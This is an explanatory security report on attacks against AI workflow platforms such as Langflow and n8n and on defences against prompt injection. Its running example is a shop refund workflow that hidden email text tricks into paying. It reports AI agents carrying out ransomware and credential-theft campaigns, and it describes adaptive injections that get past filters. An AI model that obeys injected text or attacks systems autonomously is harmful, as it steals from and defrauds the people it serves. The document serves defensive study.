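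This flaw is in the same code-testing function as CVE-2025-3248. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) notes that the attacker's code runs as root, the most powerful account on a Linux server. Pentest-Tools' entry, *Langflow &lt;=1.2.x* (2026), lists the flaw only for versions before 1.3.0, which suggests that the login check added in 2025 may already deal with it. But Langflow's maker had not confirmed that the flaw was closed, so Holm Security told owners to restrict who could reach the server as well as upgrade.

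In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit another critical flaw that let attackers run code. The flaw may have been CVE-2026-93674, which became public on 7 October, but the timing alone isn't enough to identify it. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2* (2026) describes CVE-2026-93674 as a way to run code through an import without logging in.

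Attackers were apparently still trying to exploit the 2025 flaw in November. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks the flaw, includes social media posts from that month in which an address reportedly used the flaw on one of VulnCheck's decoys to look for keys to AI services. Microsoft had linked the same address to a hacking campaign run by AI agents. The posts are brief and are not a published investigation, but an attack 19 months after a fix would not be unusual.

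### What attackers did once inside

The attackers Sysdig watched in March mostly wanted access keys. Attackers in the first wave only checked whether the server would run their code. A later attacker listed the server's files and tried to download a second program. Another copied the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and access keys. That attacker then searched for databases and configuration files and read the secrets stored in them.

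Sysdig notes that Langflow servers often hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service, as well as database logins. A thief can keep using stolen keys from another computer after the owner repairs the Langflow server, so the owner also has to replace every key the server held.

VulnCheck saw much the same on its own decoys, and its *Pwning the AI Stack* describes one visitor under the heading "Grab the Creds and Run". The attackers who used CVE-2026-0768 in late August also looked for secret keys and for ways to log in to the server remotely.

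Some attackers wanted control of the server itself. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attacks that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reported in July. The attackers used CVE-2025-3248 to install a version of Gafgyt, a long-established family of malicious programs. The program added the server to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, and used the server to flood other people's websites with traffic.

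The program did nothing else. It didn't look for other machines to infect, and it couldn't restart itself after a reboot. Cashdollar suggests that AI servers attract such attackers because they tend to have fast connections and company firewalls often let them send traffic out freely. This attack would have worked on a Langflow server that held no credentials.

Also in July, Riley (2026) reported that an AI agent had used Langflow to carry out a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment (*AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack*).

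### Exposed servers and compromised servers

Reports about these flaws often include large numbers, but most of them don't count victims.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 7,000 | Langflow servers that anyone on the internet could reach |
| Up to 15,000 | Flowise servers that anyone on the internet could reach |
| 45.6% of 63,243 | Public language-model services with at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely |
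| 275 | Addresses that sent requests matching one Langflow attack |
| 360 | Attempts on decoys through another Langflow flaw |
| More than 15,000 | Successful attacks on Langflow servers through three flaws |

Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* gives the figure of 7,000 servers in an article about one flaw, but some of them probably had the fix or were protected by a working login. TechRadar's figure for Flowise also includes servers that had already been updated. Sysdig argues that Langflow has a "massive attack surface" because more than 145,000 people have starred the project on GitHub. A star is a bookmark, so the count is a poor measure of how many people run the software.

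Wang and colleagues' percentage is more informative because it covers only the roughly 28,800 services with a known flaw. But Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for more than 90% of those services, so the percentage can't be used as a rate for Langflow or n8n. It also doesn't show how many of the services had been broken into.

The last row comes closest to a count of break-ins. SecurityWeek attributes the figure to VulnCheck, whose decoys are real Langflow servers deliberately left vulnerable, so many of the successful attacks may have been on VulnCheck's own machines. The figure also counts attacks rather than servers, so a server that attackers broke into 100 times would add 100 to the total.

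Attackers are therefore clearly looking for these servers and know what to take, but we don't know how many organisations have lost keys. Cashdollar doesn't say how many servers are in the botnet either. Holm Security advises anyone who has run an exposed server to assume that attackers got in.

### Is the person who builds a workflow trusted?

The makers of these platforms can fairly reply that running users' code is what the product is for. Cashdollar accepts that tools like Langflow need a way to test and run custom logic. If the platform treats everyone who can build a workflow as an administrator, a workflow that runs commands on the server gives the person who built it only the power they were meant to have. By that reasoning, the n8n escapes would hardly count as flaws.

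That position makes sense for a developer running Langflow alone on a laptop, who could run the same Python without it, but much less sense for a company where fifty employees build workflows on one server. The employees have different jobs and credentials, and the company expects the platform to isolate them from one another. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security described what the n8n flaws meant for such a company: "If you can create a workflow in n8n, you can own the server."

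In practice, the makers don't treat workflow authors as fully trusted. n8n patched both escapes, which it would have had little reason to do if every author were already an administrator. Pentest-Tools' *Langflow 1.7.2-1.10.0* (2026) lists CVE-2026-7873, which let a logged-in user run code on the server. The entry links to an advisory from the Langflow project, so the maintainers evidently considered at least this case a flaw. But Langflow is also designed to run Python that logged-in users write, so customers may struggle to tell which code the maintainers expect the server to withstand.

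Before giving anyone an account, a customer should find out whether the platform's maker treats people who build workflows as trusted. If so, only people who could safely have the server's password should be allowed to build them. A company that wants everyone to build workflows needs either a platform that isolates users from one another or a separate server for each team.

The dispute doesn't apply to the two Langflow flaws in the table, because the people attacking those servers weren't workflow authors. Nobody argues that a visitor to a public chatbot should be able to replace its graph with a program.

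Trusting workflow authors with the server is riskier when they use AI builders, because the company is then also trusting whatever the AI has read. For example, if n8n Assistant read a stranger's email in a failed run and was tricked into adding a node with harmful code, the platform would treat that code as if the employee using the assistant had written it.

### The same problem before language models

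Automation platforms had this weakness before anyone connected them to language models. IFTTT ("If This Then That") links online services and household devices with simple rules. In Node-RED, an open-source tool, users connect nodes on a canvas, much as they do in n8n. In *SandTrap* (2021), Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues studied both platforms and the automation service Zapier.

The researchers studied code that outsiders contribute to these platforms as ready-made apps or nodes. A malicious contributor could steal data from people who used that code and, in the worst case, take over the whole platform. The researchers also built a tool, which gives the paper its title, that runs contributed code in a sandbox and enforces detailed rules about what the code may access. n8n's community nodes raise the same problem. Neither the attacks nor the tool involved language models.

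*Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 3 November that attackers were using CVE-2026-58115, a critical flaw in Node-RED, to try to install a Linux bot and web shells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder send commands to a server. The attacks came from a single address. They resemble the attacks on Langflow closely enough that a company should probably protect both platforms in the same way.

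The newer platforms are more valuable targets in one respect, because they often hold keys to paid AI models. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon's cloud division observed between 3 October and 5 November 2026. AI agents stole credentials for AI models, and the attackers used those models to run more agents that looked for more credentials. Unlike a stolen database password, which gives an attacker one company's data, a stolen model key can let the attacker run the next attack at the victim's expense.

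## Which defences hold, and is a fixed graph safer than a free-running agent?

The shop's original refund workflow has one strong defence that took no effort to add. The builder chose its six steps before any customer's email arrived, so an email can't add a seventh step, though it might lead an agent to take an extra one.

### Steps chosen before the email arrives

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to build agents on this principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their general rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can reliably meet this standard with current kinds of language model, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

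The pattern closest to a workflow graph is plan-then-execute. The model reads the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call. In a workflow graph, a person usually writes the plan, and every run follows it.

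The other five patterns could also help the shop.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It chooses between sending an order's status and opening a complaint |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One hostile email can't change the categories of nineteen others in a batch |
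| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | The planning model handles a complaint as a named variable, without reading it |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before the outside text arrives | The program fetches the order and sends the complaint to a model without tools |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's text once it has served its purpose | The model that writes a reply sees the order record but not the email |

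Nobody seems to have run the same job as a fixed graph and as a free-running agent under the same attacks. The closest evidence comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests named the action and all its details. Others, such as "pay the bill in this file", named the action but left a detail to outside content. The most open, such as "do everything on my to-do list", left the action itself to outside content.

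With a standard injection and no defence, attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. Even on precisely worded tasks, these agents could still call any of their tools, so a graph that has no node for an unwanted action should resist attacks better than they did on those tasks.

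### The right steps with the wrong values

Plan-then-execute protects the list of steps but not the values that pass through them. In the schedule example, a hostile calendar entry can still change the text of the email to the boss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a file assistant can run only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

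The attack involving the late coffee machine followed every step of the shop's plan. The email changed the category, which led to the payment through the branch for damaged items. The workflow's steps never change, but it still breaks the general rule because a stranger's text can trigger a payment.

A fixed plan can still let an attacker choose which tools run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which a planning model had to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The model wrote a program with a branch for each of its tools, so whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. A workflow that uses a classifier to choose among branches for all of a company's tools would have much the same problem.

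A fixed graph is safer than an agent with the same tools and credentials, because an attacker can do less with it. But an agent that can only look up the sender's own orders could do less damage than a six-node graph that can pay strangers.

### Tracking where each value came from

Some newer systems also try to protect the values. They automate the taint tracking that the shop could do by hand on a printout, and block a call if its data came from a disallowed source.

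CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, builds on the dual-model pattern. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model turns the trusted request into a plan in restricted Python, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside text. An interpreter stores each extracted value with a record of its sources and who may read it. A hostile email can still change a value, but the interpreter checks the value's record against the security rules before passing the value to a tool.

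FIDES is a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (the people allowed to read it). When the system combines data, the result gets the stricter label:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- {Anna, Ben} + {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

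The second line means that if Anna and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. A strict policy would block an ordinary agent from sending the message, because it decides to send it after reading untrusted text. FIDES keeps the emails in a variable that the planning model can't see, has an isolated model write the summary, and sends the summary by referring to the variable that holds it. The emails can't affect the decision to send, so the policy allows the message. An email could still make the summary wrong or empty.

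Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without protection, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the policy checks on, none did, excluding a few cases that the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. The agent also completed far fewer tasks with the checks on, even when nobody was attacking.

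| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline claim, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, is based on comparing the last two rows. The simple average completion rate across the four areas falls from about 84% for the unprotected agent in the first row to 50% with FIDES. Using a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss. On the travel tasks, for example, it raised FIDES from 41% to 68%.

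#### Why the shop's task is a hard case

FIDES failed many of the banking tasks by design. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES refused to make a payment based on untrusted text. The refund workflow has the same problem because it is meant to pay people based on what they write. A strict policy would block every refund, including the honest customer's $38 for a cracked kettle.

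Costa and colleagues offer a compromise for tasks like this. The isolated model answers a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and the planning model sees only "yes" or "no". They argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, so a looser policy can let the agent continue. That is reasonable for a calendar entry, but an attacker targeting the shop needs only a false "yes" to the question "Was the item damaged?"

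*The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same limit in four systems, including CaMeL and FIDES. Their rules still let through, or don't cover, some actions, including payments that the user told the agent to make according to a document. Provenance tracking can establish that the claim of damage came from a customer, but not whether the machine was broken.

#### What has followed

Later tests confirm that CaMeL provides strong security but prevents some ordinary tasks from being completed. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed ordinary tasks on four of their five models. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its security rules. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model; turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed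 far fewer tasks. The paper also reports that another system, Randori, came close to perfect security without losing tasks, which would remove the main objection to this approach if the result holds outside the benchmark.

*ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and notes that the planning model must be given the format of each tool's output before it receives any, so someone has to document those formats. This may be less work on a low-code platform, where many ready-made nodes already return data in a known format.

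### Filters and training

A filter reads incoming text and removes or flags anything that looks like an injection. Filters are easy to add to a workflow, and many score well in tests that reuse the same hostile sentences, but a real attacker can reword a sentence that gets caught.

Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their software revised each injection for up to six rounds, using only the injection's success rate as feedback. A dishonest customer would have similar feedback, because they can see only which emails produce a refund. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent using GPT-4o-mini.

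| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls, and also uses a model to judge instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The filters helped, since the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence. But PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed material the agent needed, so it completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard's perfect score against the standard attack would have given anyone relying on it false confidence.

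The filters were weakest on the most open tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded about half the time. When the user tells the agent to act on whatever a document contains, hostile text doesn't have to look like an instruction. The shop has the same problem with an email that falsely says the coffee machine arrived broken.

Defences that restricted tool calls or tracked the source of data did better. No more than 11% of attacks succeeded against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE on any kind of task. Progent and ROPE also lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers who ran this comparison also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

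#### How much training helps

Model developers also train their models to ignore instructions in outside text, and some models now resist them much better than others. With no added defence, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any filter tested with that model would appear to work very well.

Willison reported failed attacks on recent Claude models, which suggests that much larger and newer models may resist attacks even better. But Ma and colleagues cite work in which attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Those attackers knew the defence, had access to the model's internal weights and used a lot of computing power. Few people who want something like a free coffee machine could mount such an attack.

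Wording the prompt more carefully is the weakest option. One common method repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. In tests on eight small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded against this method. The result matters even if larger models do better, because a shop might choose a small model to save money.

The shop should still use a well-trained model, and perhaps a filter, because they reduce the number of successful attacks. But neither should decide by itself whether to send money.

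### What ordinary controls stop and miss

The controls that companies already use for payments and databases don't depend on recognising malicious text, but each one covers only part of the problem.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow credential for each node | A node using access it doesn't need | Misuse of the access it does need |
| Bound parameters | A value changing a database command | A valid order number that belongs to someone else |
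| A list of allowed destinations | Data or requests going to an attacker's server | A false refund through the real payment provider |
| A sandbox | Code reaching the rest of the server | Harm through anything the sandbox is allowed to reach |
| A spending cap | Losses above the cap | False claims below it |
| Logs | Nothing at the time | Any harm that nobody notices later |
| A human gate | Actions that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions that look routine, or that a tired reviewer approves |

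Logs are still worth keeping because they help the shop find out what happened and whom to ask for the money back. Jin and colleagues recommend recording each decision and tool call so the owner can replay a run. For the coffee machine, the log would need to include the original email, because everything after the extraction step looked normal.

#### Sandboxes

A workflow that runs model-written code needs a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that filters for dangerous Python usually fail. It recommends running the code in the user's browser with Pyodide, so that malicious code stays inside the browser's sandbox and never reaches the company's server.

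Flowise also used Pyodide for its CSV agent, but on the server, where attackers could escape it. In NVIDIA's design, the browser provides most of the protection. An unattended workflow usually runs without a browser, so it needs a separate container or virtual machine. NVIDIA calls virtual machines demanding to build and run, which is another reason for a small shop to avoid model-written code.

#### Human gates and Meta's Rule of Two

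Meta published a simple rule in October 2025 for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Under its Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input,
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The refund workflow passed Willison's trifecta test for data theft, but it has all three of Meta's properties because it reads strangers' emails, uses the shop's payment account and sends refunds.

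The rule is a good first test because an owner can apply it to a graph in a minute, but it is less reliable as proof of safety. A workflow that posts public comments based on strangers' emails has only two of the properties but could still publish something defamatory. The limit also applies only within a single session, but a false entry in the shop's database can cause errors in next month's accounts workflow.

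Supervision usually means that a person must approve an action before it runs, a step that few public n8n templates appear to include. Approval steps work best when they are rare. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions and that people stop reading requests they find annoying, but they don't measure this approval fatigue. In the Anthropic experiment that Willison described, few testers refused even a clearly dangerous command.

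Even an alert reviewer can approve a harmful action without the right information. The coding agent Aider asks its user to confirm before it fetches a web address. *AgentLens* describes a flaw in which a project's instructions presented an internal server address as ordinary documentation. If the user confirmed the request, Aider contacted the internal server, because no code checked the destination. The confirmation step didn't help because fetching documentation looked like a normal part of the job.

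If the shop's manager saw only "Refund $95 for a damaged item?", she would probably approve it. She would be much more likely to spot the problem if the request showed the original email beside the order record.

### Tools that look for missing checks

Auditing tools can search an agent's code for places where these controls are missing. *AgentLens* draws a graph of the agent's parts, traces paths from outside input to dangerous operations, then runs the agent to check whether each path leads to real harm. On five open-source coding agents, it followed 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have entries in the public catalogue of flaws. An audit took about 40 minutes on average.

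Its developers also tested it on Langflow, where it confirmed 11 vulnerabilities. Another tool, AgentFuzz, confirmed three, and Agent Audit, the scanner built by Zhang and colleagues, confirmed none. Agent Audit had done very well on its own developers' test set, so a high score on a small set of prepared examples doesn't guarantee that a scanner will find vulnerabilities on a real platform.

The two tools work differently, which explains part of the gap. Agent Audit reads code without running it and can check 22,000 lines in under a second, so it is practical to run after every change. But it doesn't follow data from one function to another, and it raised six false alarms in its own test.

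*AgentLens* also misses some flaws. It found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 alone found at most two, so the tool's method clearly helped. *AgentLens* acknowledges that its tests mainly covered coding agents, and that nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents it audited.

Both tools draw on a list of the ten main security risks for agents, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The list is a useful reminder of what to look for, including hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework gives broader advice on managing AI risks across an organisation. The shop can't use either document to determine whether its own refund rule is sound.

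The shop could do that with the path test from Xavier and colleagues' *Agentproof*, counting both human approvals and nodes that check a claim. The six-node workflow would fail because it has neither.

### The refund workflow, rebuilt

The shop can combine several of these defences without giving up automation. The main change is to move the payment decision out of n8n and into a small refund service, an ordinary program that runs on a separate server and contains no model.

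1. An email to the support inbox starts a run, as before.
2. A model with no tools reads that one email and returns an order number and a category. It no longer returns an amount.
3. If the category is "damaged item", n8n sends the order number to the refund service. Other emails go to staff.
4. The service looks up the order with a bound parameter and emails a confirmation link to the address in the order record, whoever sent the complaint.
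5. Once the customer confirms, the service reads the price from the order record and applies the shop's limits.
6. It pays small refunds automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who sees the original email and the order record together. If nobody answers, no money goes out.
7. The service writes the log and the staff message from its own records, without using the model's wording.

Only the refund service holds the payment credential. The model never had it, but n8n did, so anyone who took over the n8n server could have used the credential. Now n8n has only a key for sending order numbers to the service.

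Suppose the shop allows automatic refunds of up to $40 each and $400 a day. The rules in step 5 might then look like this:

```text
After the customer confirms order N:
    find the record for order N
    if it already has a refund, stop
    if the price is over $40, ask an employee
    if today's automatic refunds would exceed $400, ask an employee
    mark the order as refunded
    pay the price in the record
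```

The service has to run the checks and mark the order in one indivisible operation, so that two confirmations arriving together can't both produce a payment. For the same reason, it marks the order before paying. If the payment then fails, an employee has to correct the record, but that is easier than recovering a second refund.

The table shows how the two versions would handle the same problems.

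| What happens | Six-node workflow | Rebuilt workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text calls the late $95 coffee machine damaged | Pays $95 | Sends the case to an employee, because it is over $40 |
| The model returns another customer's order number | Refunds the wrong order | Asks that customer to confirm, and otherwise does nothing |
| An email asks for $90 for a $38 kettle | May pay $90 | Pays $38 at most |
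| A customer asks for the same refund twice | May pay twice | Pays once |
| An attacker sends 100 hostile emails in a day | May pay almost $10,000 | Pays at most $400 without an employee |
| An attacker takes over the n8n server | Exposes the payment credential | Exposes the inbox and other logins, but not the payment credential |
| A customer lies about a $38 kettle | Pays $38 | Pays $38 |

None of these improvements depends on the model detecting an attack. The $400 daily limit would still apply even if the model followed the instructions in every hostile email.

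#### The remaining risk and the cost

The last row of the table shows the remaining risk. A customer with a real order under $40 can still falsely claim that it arrived broken, without any injection. If dishonest customers used up the whole allowance every day, the shop would lose $12,000 in 30 days. Limiting each customer to one automatic refund a year would make that much harder, since an attacker would need many genuine orders from different accounts. The shop could also ask for the item back, but the postage for a $38 kettle might cost more than the fraud.

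The new design creates some smaller problems. A stranger could guess order numbers and cause customers to receive confirmation emails, so the service should send only one per order. A burst of false claims could use up the daily limit and delay legitimate refunds. The refund service could also have bugs, although a short program with one job is much easier to check than an entire automation platform.

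Honest customers have to click a link and may wait for an employee. Suppose the shop gets 20 damage claims a day, half of them for more than $40. If an employee spends four minutes on each of those ten, the human gate takes 40 minutes a day. Raising the limit to $100 would save most of that time but let the coffee machine refund through again.

The shop should also consider whether it needs a model here. A signed-in customer could open the order page and press a button marked "arrived damaged", which would supply the order number and category without any free text to interpret. People could still lie, but hidden instructions would have no model to influence. The shop could keep the model for sorting emails that don't fit a button.
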